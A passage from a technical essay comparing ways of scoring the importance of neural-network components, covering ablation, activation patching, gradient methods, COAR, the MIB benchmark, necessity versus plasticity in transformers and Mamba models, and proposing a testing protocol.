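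output after removal = b + the sum of w(i) over the components left in place

where the output is the correct class's margin. Their method, COAR, removes thousands of random sets of components, records the margin each time, and finds the weights by linear regression. It needs only forward passes.

They used new random sets to test COAR, single ablation, neuron conductance and a gradient score (the gradient multiplied by the change that ablation makes to a component's parameters). The table shows the average Pearson correlation between predicted and actual margins in three image classifiers.

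| Network | Components | Share removed | COAR | Single ablation | Gradient score | Neuron conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Single ablation beat the gradient score in all three networks, but Michel and colleagues found that gradients ranked heads better for pruning. Both results can be right, because Michel and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked heads and measured performance on a whole dataset, while Shah and colleagues removed random sets of components and predicted the margin on each image. Single ablation also became much less accurate as the sets grew. When Shah and colleagues removed 10% of ResNet-50 instead of 5%, the correlation for single ablation fell from 0.34 to 0.10, and COAR's fell from 0.65 to 0.48.

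The comparison favours COAR because it learns from the same kind of random removal it is tested on. It also used far more compute, running 50,000 to 200,000 sets of removed components per network, while single ablation takes one run per component. Shah and colleagues report that COAR still did better with half to a fifth as many sets. With a fifth as many, it would need 20,000 runs for ResNet-50 and 40,000 for ViT-B/16, fewer than single ablation needs for either network.

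They didn't test a structural score, but it would be easy to add one by summing the scores of the removed components and correlating the total with the damage. The damage should be averaged over many inputs, because most structural scores give a component the same value on every input.

The share of units removed can change which one looks most important. Suppose an experimenter removes each unit in the four-unit network independently with probability α. Unit a matters only when b is missing, so regression gives it a weight of α. Unit c gets 0.3 whatever α is, so it ranks above a at α = 0.1 but below it at α = 0.5. A comparison should therefore test several values of α.

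### Networks with planted circuits

Researchers can also build a network so that they know in advance which components matter. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes a later benchmark, InterpBench, as offering more realistic transformers with known circuits.

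These tests don't have to treat an ablation ranking as the truth, but they may favour structural scores. A compiler doesn't need to give large weights to parts that the program doesn't use, so even a score as simple as weight size might identify the circuit. InterpBench's networks are trained, which makes this less likely. However, training a network to compute in chosen components may suppress the redundancy and self-repair that make importance hard to measure in ordinary networks.

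A researcher can train a behaviour into a network without choosing which components produce it. Shah and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which half of the airplane pictures contained a blue square. Adding the square to test images of all kinds made the network classify many of them as airplanes, and accuracy fell from 89% to 37%. Using ten pairs of images with and without the square, COAR identified 25 components responsible for the error. Removing them raised accuracy on the marked images to 84% and lowered it on clean ones only to 88%. Other scores could be tested on the same task, but a score computed without reference to the task could not distinguish the components that detect the square from other important ones.

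Which method does better can also depend on the kind of signal researchers plant. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) scored a network's inputs (simulated genes) instead of its components. When a single gene determined the answer, the plain gradient ranked that gene first every time, while integrated gradients did so 70% of the time. When the signal was spread over a pathway of interacting genes, integrated gradients assigned 72% of their total score to the right genes, compared with 46% for the plain gradient. A benchmark with only one kind of planted signal would have given a misleading answer about which method is better.

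### Circuits found by patching

Researchers often test a new score by checking whether it recovers a known circuit, such as the one for the names task in GPT-2 small. Researchers found most of these circuits by patching, which gives patching an advantage. A component is in the published circuit because patching it had a large effect, so a ranking by patching will tend to recover it. If patching misses a component, it is also missing from the circuit, and the test counts it as an error when a new score finds it.

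In the four-unit network, a researcher who removed one unit at a time would publish a circuit containing only c. Single ablation would recover that circuit perfectly. A score that ranks the redundant pair a and b first would have a precision of zero for its top two units, even though removing that pair does the most damage. A researcher who restored one unit at a time would publish a circuit containing a, b and c, and the same top two units would have a precision of 1.

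The choice of contrasting prompt also matters. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, point out that swapping the names in the names task can make different heads look necessary than changing the sentence template does. A published circuit records the results of one such choice. Recovering that circuit is good evidence that a score can replace patching and use less compute, but it can't show that the score is better than patching.

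### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, doesn't need a published circuit. It takes a ranking, keeps the top-ranked part of the network, ablates the rest, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. It repeats this at many circuit sizes. For a circuit C,

faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(nothing kept)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing kept)]

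where m measures the preference for the correct answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) defines MIB's two summary scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness over circuit sizes, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best.

CPR and CMD can disagree. Suppose a method finds a small circuit with a faithfulness of 0.6 and a larger one with 1.4, which means the larger circuit favors the correct answer more strongly than the model does. CPR averages the two to 1.0, the same score as for a method whose circuits match the model at both sizes. CMD averages their distances from 1 and gives 0.4, while the matching circuits would get 0. CMD is the better choice for a researcher who wants to explain the model.

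Gradient methods have done well on MIB. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that an ensemble combining three EAP-based methods with edge pruning, a procedure that learns which connections to keep, had the best overall scores on a 2025 competition's leaderboard. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) tested RelP, another gradient method, on Llama 3.1.

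Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, used MIB's measures to test a score that needs no gradients. To find the components that favour "Paris" over "Rome", they run each word through the model on its own and take the difference between the two vectors at the last layer. This difference gives a direction. They also run two contrasting prompts, one about France and one about Italy, and compute

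direct score(i) = (output of i on the France prompt − its output on the Italy prompt) · direction

The method then divides each component's score among the earlier components that supplied its input. It never patches a component and runs the rest of the network, but it does recompute single heads with mixed inputs from both prompts to divide credit among their queries, keys and values. It also requires chosen answers and matched prompts, so it lacks the main advantages of a score computed from weights.

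Saurez and colleagues describe their results as comparable to those of gradient methods. Over 11 combinations of model and task, the average CMD was 0.06 for their score, 0.05 for EAP and 0.03 for EAP-IG. Their score beat EAP once, tied three times and lost seven times. It lost to EAP-IG every time. CMD is the safer measure here because some of their CPR figures appear to be misprints. They attribute part of the gap to simplifications, such as ignoring indirect effects from earlier token positions. They didn't compare their score with a random ranking, actual patching or a trivial score such as activation size. Without these comparisons, a CMD of 0.06 is hard to interpret, because a crude ranking might have done nearly as well.

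Like other tests that ablate almost everything, MIB also has the weakness of leaving the network in an unnatural state. It measures whether the remaining parts are sufficient to produce the behaviour, so a ranking that does well on it may still predict poorly which removals will break that behaviour.

### Removal followed by retraining

Retraining the network after each removal avoids such unnatural states. In remove-and-retrain (ROAR) tests, researchers delete the parts that a score ranks highest, retrain the network without them, and measure how much accuracy it loses. Deleting the parts that a better score ranks highest should cause a bigger loss. Researchers developed the test to compare scores for inputs such as pixels, but they could also apply it to components.

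For components, retraining changes what the test measures. Suppose units a and b both equal 1 when the correct answer is yes and 0 when it is no, and the network outputs yes if a + b is above 1.5. Setting a to zero makes the network always output no. If half of the correct answers are yes, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Retraining can lower the threshold to 0.5, which restores accuracy to 100% because b carries the same information as a.

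*Shannon observables* makes this distinction exact for the log loss:

rise in loss = information lost + increase in mismatch

The mismatch is the part of the loss caused by the later layers not making the best use of what they receive. In the example, all of the damage is mismatch. Re-fitting the later layers perfectly would eliminate the mismatch and leave only the loss due to missing information. Retraining the whole network can reduce the loss further, since the remaining units can learn to carry the information that the deleted unit carried.

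A retraining test therefore favours scores such as vulnerability, which find irreplaceable components, over scores that rank redundant components highly. It suits an engineer who plans to retrain after pruning, but is less useful to a researcher who wants to know what the existing network does. It requires a new training run for every set of deletions, and retraining may hide differences between scores, as fine-tuning did in the pruning experiments.

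### Differences between layers

Whatever the target, a score can look accurate just because it identifies the important layers. Suppose a network has two layers of three components.

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation effects | 10, 11, 12 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Scores | 9, 8, 7 | 3, 2, 1 |

The differences in rank are 2, 0 and 2 in each layer, so the sum of their squares is 16 and

ρ = 1 − 6 × 16 / (6 × 35) = 0.54

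Within each layer the correlation is −1, so the score puts the components in exactly the wrong order, even though the overall correlation would be respectable in a paper. Ranking every early component above every late one, with ties within each layer, gives a correlation of 0.88, so the score does worse than layer number alone.

The opposite error happened with the digit classifiers above. Gradient × activation had a correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 with ablation damage within each layer, but −0.30 when the researchers pooled the layers. Anyone who looked only at the pooled figure would have concluded that neurons with high gradient scores tend to be unimportant.

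Other researchers had reported that neurons carrying more information about the correct label were less important. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) attributed this result to differences between layers. Removing neurons from earlier layers did more damage than removing them from later ones, so the negative correlation could arise if the most informative neurons were mostly in later layers. Within the first hidden layer of a network trained on pictures of clothing, removing neurons with low information scores did less damage than removing random ones, as expected. But in the second layer, removing the neurons with the lowest KL selectivity, one of these scores, did more damage than random removal.

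Comparisons should report the correlation within layers, as Chen and colleagues did, as well as the overall correlation. An engineer pruning a whole network still needs an accurate overall ranking, but that ranking should at least be more accurate than one based on layer number alone.

### The noise ceiling

Ablation effects come from a limited number of examples, so part of each one is noise. Write

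measured effect = true effect + noise

The reliability of the measurements is the share of their variance that comes from true differences between components. A researcher can estimate it by measuring the effects again on fresh examples and correlating the two sets of results. If the noise is unrelated to the score, a score equal to the true effect has a correlation with the measured effect of

standard deviation of true effects / standard deviation of measured effects = √reliability

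With a reliability of 0.49, even this perfect score can be expected to reach only 0.7. (The formula is exact for Pearson correlation and approximate for rank correlation.)

Suppose a structural score has a correlation of 0.6 with the measured ablation effects. Dividing by the ceiling of 0.7 gives an estimated correlation of 0.86 with the true effects. The measured ablation effects have a correlation of only 0.7 with the true ones, so the structural score would be the better guide. But measuring the ablations on four times as many examples would cut the noise variance to a quarter and raise their correlation with the true effects to 0.89, slightly above the structural score's 0.86. A claim that structure beats ablation should therefore include how much data the ablation used.

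In Huang's copying experiment, the ceiling was about 0.99, judging by how closely the two halves of the data agreed. It was probably much lower in Saha Roy's experiment, where most heads' effects were no larger than the variation between identical runs.

If researchers compute the score and the ablation effects on the same examples, the two can share noise. A gradient score might then exceed the ceiling by fitting the peculiarities of those examples. Measuring the ablation effects on separate examples prevents this.

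### When two circuits count as the same

Lists of important components can also overlap heavily because of how researchers construct them. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to choose the next step in simple logic proofs written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They compared a normal network with one in which training had fixed 75% of the weights at zero. They listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each network's circuit, and defined overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

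The overlap of 0.666 is weak evidence that the two networks use much the same heads, because many heads had equal scores and the code broke the ties in numerical order. Both lists therefore tended to include the same low-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

The random baseline matters just as much. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163 between the networks. Random draws weighted by the groups' scores gave 0.155, so the networks had almost nothing in common beyond what those scores would produce by chance (p = 0.32). Extracting the circuit twice from the same network gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80. But in the network with most weights at zero, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, so the high overlap there is weak evidence of repeatability.

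A small overlap can be equally misleading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, varying only how common the copied words were in the training data. Their extraction method, ACDC, removes connections that have little effect when patched. Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, which would normally suggest that the models process the two kinds of words differently.

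They then tested each circuit on the other kinds of words. Connections that seemed specific to one kind also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common words also gave no evidence of separate mechanisms. Even repeated extractions on the same kind of word produced different circuits. The researchers conclude that ACDC picks one of many equivalent circuits each time.

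In the four-unit network, for example, a method that removes one unit at a time can drop either a or b, but not both. It ends with a and c or with b and c, depending on which unit it tests first. The two circuits have the same output but overlap by only one third.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether the transfer tests could detect separate mechanisms by training small transformers on a task with two rules. The networks had to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the transfer tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed very small differences in the Pythia models, or differences within a single component.

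They also found that the standard way of testing a circuit can hide these problems. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection from a component if any of its connections is in the circuit. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen connections.

When a structural score disagrees with one extracted circuit, the components it selects may therefore form an equally good alternative. Researchers can test this by removing or keeping those components and measuring the result.

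### A protocol

A test of these methods could start with copying in GPT-2 small, which is cheap to run and has only 144 heads.

1. **Use the same heads and the same task.** Score all 144 heads by the structural method, by single ablation, and by at least two gradient methods. Measure damage by the log-probability of the right word. Choose the heads without using any of the scores.
2. **Hold out data.** Compute the scores on one set of examples, tune any settings on a second, and measure the target on a third. Measure the target twice on separate examples to estimate the noise ceiling.
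3. **Predict joint removals.** Remove several hundred random sets of 7, 14 and 36 heads (about 5%, 10% and 25%), and correlate the damage with the sum of each method's scores. Then remove each method's own top heads together. Repeat both tests with a second kind of ablation, so that the result doesn't depend on the replacement.
4. **Include trivial baselines.** Rank the heads by layer number, by the size of their weights and by the size of their activations. A structural score that can't beat these has added nothing.
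5. **Repeat the test on a randomly initialised network.** It has no copying ability to lose, so measure damage by how much its whole output distribution changes. If the score predicts damage equally well there, it probably reflects the architecture and not what the network learned.
6. **Use matched controls.** Compare the damage from each method's top heads with that from 1,000 random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer and exclude the selected ones. If a layer has too few heads left, as in Pythia-2.8B, choose a smaller group.
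7. **Give every method the same compute.** A gradient score on 1,000 examples takes about as much computation as 3,000 forward passes. Single ablation with that budget can test each of the 144 heads on only about 20 examples. Repeat the comparison at several budgets, because ablation improves as its noise falls.
8. **Report the results within layers as well as overall.** Break ties at random, give the overlap expected by chance, and repeat the whole test on several tasks and separately trained models. A structural score does better than single ablation if it predicts the held-out joint removals more accurately at the same compute budget, and if its lead is larger than the variation between models.

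## What do disagreements between rankings show about importance?

Two scores can rank the same components differently either because both are noisy measurements of one quantity or because they measure different quantities. More data will bring the rankings together if the cause is noise, but will only make the disagreement clearer if the quantities differ.

Suppose each score is a component's true importance plus its own independent noise. Then the expected correlation between the two scores is

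√(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second score)

where reliability is again the share of variance that isn't noise. Two scores with a reliability of 0.8 should correlate at about 0.8, and very unreliable ones at close to 0. Noise can't produce a negative correlation that persists on new data. It also can't explain why one score is better at predicting one outcome while the other is better at predicting another.

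Noise certainly explains some disagreements, such as those over the many heads in Saha Roy's experiment with effects too small to measure reliably.

### Selective units and editable layers

An early reason to suspect different quantities came from image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image:

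selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and m₂ is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 4 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.6. Researchers had often treated such units as the important ones because they are easy to interpret. But selectivity turned out to be a poor predictor of how much damage removing a unit did. A selective unit may have backups, and a unit that responds to several classes can still help to separate them from the rest.

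In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap in language models. They examined causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a factual prompt, then restores activations layer by layer to see which layers bring back the right answer. Other researchers had used it to choose which layer to edit when changing a stored fact. Hase and colleagues edited facts at many layers and found that tracing gave almost no guidance on where an edit would work best. Knowing which layer they had edited predicted success much better. Because the layer predicted success so well, noise in measuring success can't explain why tracing failed.

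In both cases the two measurements were nearly unrelated, which could happen if one of them were very unreliable. Opposite rankings would be stronger evidence of a real disagreement.

### Necessity and plasticity

Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) found a disagreement between rankings in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* They scored every layer on necessity and plasticity. Necessity is the layer's ablation effect, the rise in loss when they bypass it. Plasticity is the size (Frobenius norm) of the change in the layer's weights during fine-tuning.

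They used LoRA for the second score. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and learns a small matrix to add to them. They calculated the rank correlation between the two scores across a model's layers and averaged it over ten tasks. They call this necessity–plasticity alignment.

They compared transformers with state-space models, which replace attention with a running summary of the text that each layer updates token by token. Mamba is the main family of these models. In the table, the Llama and Qwen3 models are transformers. The last column shows results for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights instead of LoRA.

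| Model | Alignment | Without the first layer | With full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.74 | −0.69 | −0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.48 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.62 | −0.59 | −0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.01 | 0.05 | not tested |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.23 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
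| Qwen3-14B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.07 | 0.10 | not tested |
| Mamba-130m | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Mamba-370m | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Mamba-790m | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 0.28 | 0.29 | not tested |

In all eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, ranking layers by how much damage bypassing them does correlates negatively with ranking them by how much fine-tuning changes them. Bypassing early layers does the most damage, while fine-tuning changes late layers the most. In the Mamba models, bypassing layers near either end does the most damage and fine-tuning mostly changes the middle, but the two rankings still overlap enough to correlate positively.

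Independent noise can't explain values like −0.74 and −0.62. The smaller values are less certain because unrelated rankings of 16 to 40 layers will sometimes reach ±0.3 by chance, so the results for only about half of these transformers are convincing individually. Most of the Mamba values could also individually be due to chance, and the best evidence for them is that all four are positive. RWKV6-3B, another model without attention, had an alignment of 0.54. Falcon-Mamba-7B had −0.02, so the paper's statement that every Mamba-style model was positive is slightly too strong.

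### Do the controls hold?

Leaving out the first layer moved the average alignment of the eight smaller transformers only from −0.39 to −0.35, even though bypassing that layer accounted for 62% of the total damage in the average transformer. Full fine-tuning gave the same sign in all 13 models that Abbes and colleagues retrained, including two not in the table, so the result is unlikely to come from LoRA putting its changes in unusual places.

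A third control, with less reassuring results, addressed a mismatch between the two scores. Bypassing a layer removes its attention and its MLP, but the LoRA updates covered only some of the matrices in each. The researchers therefore measured both scores on the attention part alone and then on the MLP alone. The correlations between the scores stayed negative in Llama-3.1-8B, at −0.58 for attention and −0.27 for the MLP. In Qwen3-8B they were −0.07 and +0.15, so much of that model's disagreement may come from comparing different parts of a layer. Plasticity itself was measured quite reliably, since ranking layers by changes to attention and ranking them by changes to MLPs gave similar results, with correlations of 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.66 in Qwen3-8B.

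Comparing transformers with Mamba models also means comparing networks with different training. Zamba2-2.7B avoids this problem because it contains both kinds of block. Its nine attention blocks, which make up 16.7% of its layers, received 36.3% of the LoRA changes but accounted for only 10.4% of the damage from bypassing layers. The same disagreement therefore appears inside one network, although nobody has repeated the test on a hybrid with a different mix of blocks.

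The effect is absent in the two largest transformers. Abbes and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning also changing some early layers in large models, which makes the two rankings overlap. This fits Qwen3-32B, where layers 4 to 6 and 60 to 63 were among those that changed most. It fits Llama-3.1-70B less well, because the layers that changed most were still near the end for most tasks. The general claim that necessity and plasticity are opposites in transformers therefore has no support above 14 billion parameters.

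### Where other scores fall

Abbes and colleagues also ranked the transformers' layers by simpler scores. The size of the loss gradient with respect to a layer's weights had an average rank correlation of 0.47 with necessity and −0.66 with plasticity. For the size of a layer's activations, the correlations were −0.35 and 0.84. Activation size is a structural score, since it can be computed without gradients or interventions. In these models it was good at predicting which layers' weights fine-tuning would change, but it ranked layers in roughly the wrong order for pruning.

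Depth may explain much of this. Activations in a transformer tend to grow with depth as each layer adds to the residual stream, so a score based on their size will often rank late layers first. A score would then seem to track plasticity simply because it rises with depth, or necessity because it falls. Layer number alone might work as well as either kind of score, but the study doesn't report it as a baseline.

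Plasticity did help predict how much a model forgets an earlier task. The researchers fine-tuned a few layers on one task, then fine-tuned the same layers on a second task and measured the loss of performance on the first. In transformers, perplexity on the first task grew 3.24-fold on average when they trained the most plastic layers and 2.33-fold when they trained the least plastic. The smallest model accounts for much of this difference, with ratios of 6.83 and 2.67. In state-space models, the averages were 2.11 and 2.00, though individual models differed widely in both directions.

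But the most plastic layers weren't usually the best to train. Across six transformers and four choices of how many layers to adapt, training the most plastic layers gave better results than training the least plastic on only about a quarter of the tasks. Like the editing results, this suggests that "where to change the model" can refer to more than one quantity. Some layers may change a lot during fine-tuning even though those changes aren't necessary.

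### What fine-tuning changes and what it uses

A layer's weights can also change without changing its behaviour much. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how much each head's attention changed when they fine-tuned four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For each token, they calculated the KL divergence between the head's attention distribution before and after fine-tuning, then averaged over heads to get one number per layer.

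They then used EAP to find the 400 most important connections in each fine-tuned model. These connections joined components in layers that were largely unrelated to the layers where attention had changed most. A researcher who studied only the layers that fine-tuning changed could therefore miss most of the components that perform the task.

EAP is a gradient score, so Li and colleagues checked it by patching. Corrupting the selected connections did much more damage than corrupting the same number of random ones, and keeping only the components that the selected connections joined preserved at least 90% of performance. These results support the selection as a group but don't confirm how EAP ranks the connections within it.

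Li and colleagues found no correlation, whereas Abbes and colleagues found opposite rankings. Both results can be true because Li and colleagues measured changes in attention instead of changes in weights, and importance in the fine-tuned model instead of the original one.

### Carrying content and being needed

Two interventions on the same component can also measure different things. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compare swapping with zeroing. They divide GPT-2 small into 24 groups, one for the attention and one for the MLP in each layer, and intervene on a group's output at the last token of the prompt. A swap replaces this output with the same group's output on another prompt. For both interventions, they calculate

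index = average of (Y − Y′)² / (2 × variance of Y)

where Y is the correct answer's logit minus a wrong answer's, and Y′ is the same difference after the intervention. For two unrelated prompts, the average of (Y − Y′)² is twice the variance, so an intervention that replaced the answer with an unrelated one would score 1. They call the method Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, after a standard way of dividing up the variance of a model's output.

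To see what the comparison measures, suppose a component simply adds a number to Y. Over many prompts, this number has an average of μ and a variance of s². Then

average squared change from a swap = 2s²

average squared change from zeroing = s² + μ²

A swap does more damage than zeroing when s² is larger than μ², meaning that the component's contribution varies a lot between prompts relative to its average size. Zeroing does more damage when the contribution is large and steady. Guo and colleagues prove a more general version of this, and interpret the varying components as carrying task content and the steady ones as supporting the computation.

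| Component's contribution to Y | Squared change, swap | Squared change, zeroing | Average fall in Y, zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 on half of prompts, −3 on the rest | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| +3 on every prompt | 0 | 9 | 3 |

On a factual recall task with prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the first-layer MLP had the highest swap index of all 24 groups, at 0.181, and a zeroing index of 0.078. On standard scores, it ranked ninth by zero ablation, eleventh by direct effect and thirteenth by AtP\*.

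Part of that gap comes from how the changes were averaged, not from the intervention. The zero-ablation ranking apparently used the average fall in Y, in which gains and losses cancel, as in the first row of the table. When Guo and colleagues squared the changes before averaging them, this MLP also ranked first under zero and mean ablation. They also present mean ablation as a check, because a swap still did more damage (0.170 against 0.103). But if effects are additive, mean ablation gives s² and a swap gives 2s², so a swap would do more damage for every component whose contribution varies.

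The strongest part of the study identifies what information each group carries. Guo and colleagues chose prompts for the swap that shared either the subject (such as a company) or the relation (such as who owns it). With both different, the first MLP's index was 0.214. It fell to 0.081 when the relation was the same, but only to 0.172 when the subject was the same. In the attention of layer 9 (counting from 0), the index fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the subject was the same and hardly changed when the relation was the same. So the two groups carry different information, which a single importance score can't show. But the early MLP may carry something simpler than a relation, because its output at the last token depends mainly on the prompt's final word, such as "by" or "in", and prompts about the same relation often end with the same word.

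The roles also depend on the task. On the names task, the first MLP was more sensitive to zeroing than to swapping, and attention in layers 9 and 10 had the largest swap effects relative to zeroing. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, swapping the first layer's attention affected factual recall more than swapping any other group, but zeroing it did even more damage.

Guo and colleagues then kept only the top groups from each ranking and zeroed the others at the last token. The table shows the share of prompts on which the model still preferred the right answer to the wrong one, followed by the share of the average logit difference that remained. The intact model preferred the right answer on 91.2% of prompts, and guessing would give 50%.

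| How they chose the groups | 2 kept | 4 kept | 8 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap index | 70.0%, 78.5% | 75.4%, 50.2% | 81.6%, 76.4% |
| Zero ablation | 57.4%, 26.4% | 78.0%, 44.9% | 81.4%, 63.6% |
| Size of the group's output | 64.2%, 37.6% | 64.2%, 36.0% | 81.4%, 63.6% |
| Random | 59.5%, 26.7% | 63.1%, 35.6% | 67.7%, 40.0% |

Zero ablation chose no better than chance when two groups were kept, and the size of a group's output, a structural score, did better. That advantage reversed with four groups and disappeared with eight. Single ablation tests which groups the model can't do without, so it wasn't designed to find a pair that can work alone.

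### Roles that depend on the other heads

The components discussed so far each had a definite role for a given task and test, but Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) found in *Causal Head Gating* that many attention heads don't. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and use gradient descent to find the gates that make the correct text most probable, without changing the model's weights. If a head has no effect, its gate could end up at any value, so they fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a small reward for keeping heads (giving gates G⁺) and once with a small reward for removing them (giving G⁻).

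| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

They applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Switching off the heads with the highest facilitating scores made the correct text less probable, switching off interfering heads made it more probable, and switching off irrelevant ones had almost no effect. On average, about a quarter of the heads were facilitating for syntax questions and about half for mathematics.

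The roles were much less stable when Nam and colleagues repeated the fit with ten random seeds. On the syntax questions, 72.1% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B were facilitating in at least one run, but only 1.2% were facilitating in all ten. The roles were more consistent for mathematics, where the corresponding figures were 81.1% and 38.3%.

Some of this disagreement may be noise, since gradient descent can settle on slightly different gates each time. But Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each enough for the task. In the four-unit network, for instance, one run could label unit a facilitating and its backup b irrelevant, and another could do the opposite. More data wouldn't settle which labels are right, because each unit's role depends on whether the other is present.

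In a similar case, Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted equivalent circuits for rare and common words. When they overwrote the residual stream at the point of prediction with its value from a prompt with a rarer or more common word, the output followed that other prompt at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest of their models.

Two rankings can disagree because of noise or because they measure different quantities. They can also disagree because several answers are equally good and each method returns a different one.

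### Can structure explain what a network does?

If importance has several meanings, structural scores might measure a separate one. Some philosophers of science go further and argue that structure can explain behaviour directly. Huneman (2010), in *Topological Explanations and Robustness in Biological Sciences*, defends explanations that depend on a system's pattern of connections rather than the details of its parts. In the classic example, nobody could walk through Königsberg crossing each of its seven bridges exactly once, whatever their speed or destination, because each of the city's four areas of land had an odd number of bridges.

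In a neural network, a unit with no path to the output can't affect it, whatever the unit's activation, and we don't need an experiment to show that. But a path only makes an effect possible. Unit d in the four-unit network, for example, has a strong connection to the output but never sends a signal through it.

Craver (2016), in *The Explanatory Power of Network Models*, replies that whether a graph explains anything depends on what its links represent and can't be determined from its mathematics alone. A graph of correlations between brain regions may be good evidence about how the brain works, but its links need not be causal connections. The same applies to the correlation graphs used to find hubs in language models.

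Transformers pose a further problem for topological explanation. Every component writes to a stream that all later layers can read, so the wiring diagram without weights is the same before and after training and can't explain what a particular model has learned. Adding the weights shows which connections are strong, but that is still a fact about capacity. Even wiring alignment, which predicted how strongly later components respond, started from neurons that interventions had already shown to be in use.

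Wiring may still explain patterns shared by a whole family of models. Abbes and colleagues propose that early layers are the most necessary in transformers because everything later builds on what they add to the stream. This can't be the full explanation, since Mamba layers also add to a stream. The researchers argue that only the first layer of a transformer introduces the input, whereas every Mamba layer reads the current token through its own gate. But those gates also take their input from the stream, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. The researchers suggest testing their explanation directly by feeding the original token vectors into every layer of a transformer and checking whether necessity and plasticity stop being opposed, but they haven't run this test.

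### Five senses of importance

The table matches each sense of importance to the scores that track it best. Some scores appear under a sense they only estimate.

| Sense | Question | Scores that track it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Could the component affect the output if it were active? | Outgoing weight size, coupling coefficient, wiring alignment | High for connections that the network never uses |
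| Use | Does the output depend on what the component writes on these inputs? | Activation patching, swap index; direct effect and LOCOS for direct contributions | Depends on the contrasting prompts or the chosen answer |
| Necessity | How much performance is lost without it? | Ablation, with gradient scores as an estimate; COAR for joint removals | Single removals miss redundant components |
| Sufficiency | How much of the behaviour survives with only these components? | Patching from a working run into a failed one, tests that keep only a circuit, gates fitted with a reward for removal | Several different sets can be enough |
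| Plasticity | How much does fine-tuning change it? | Size of the weight update; activation size across layers in the transformers tested | Doesn't show where training works best |
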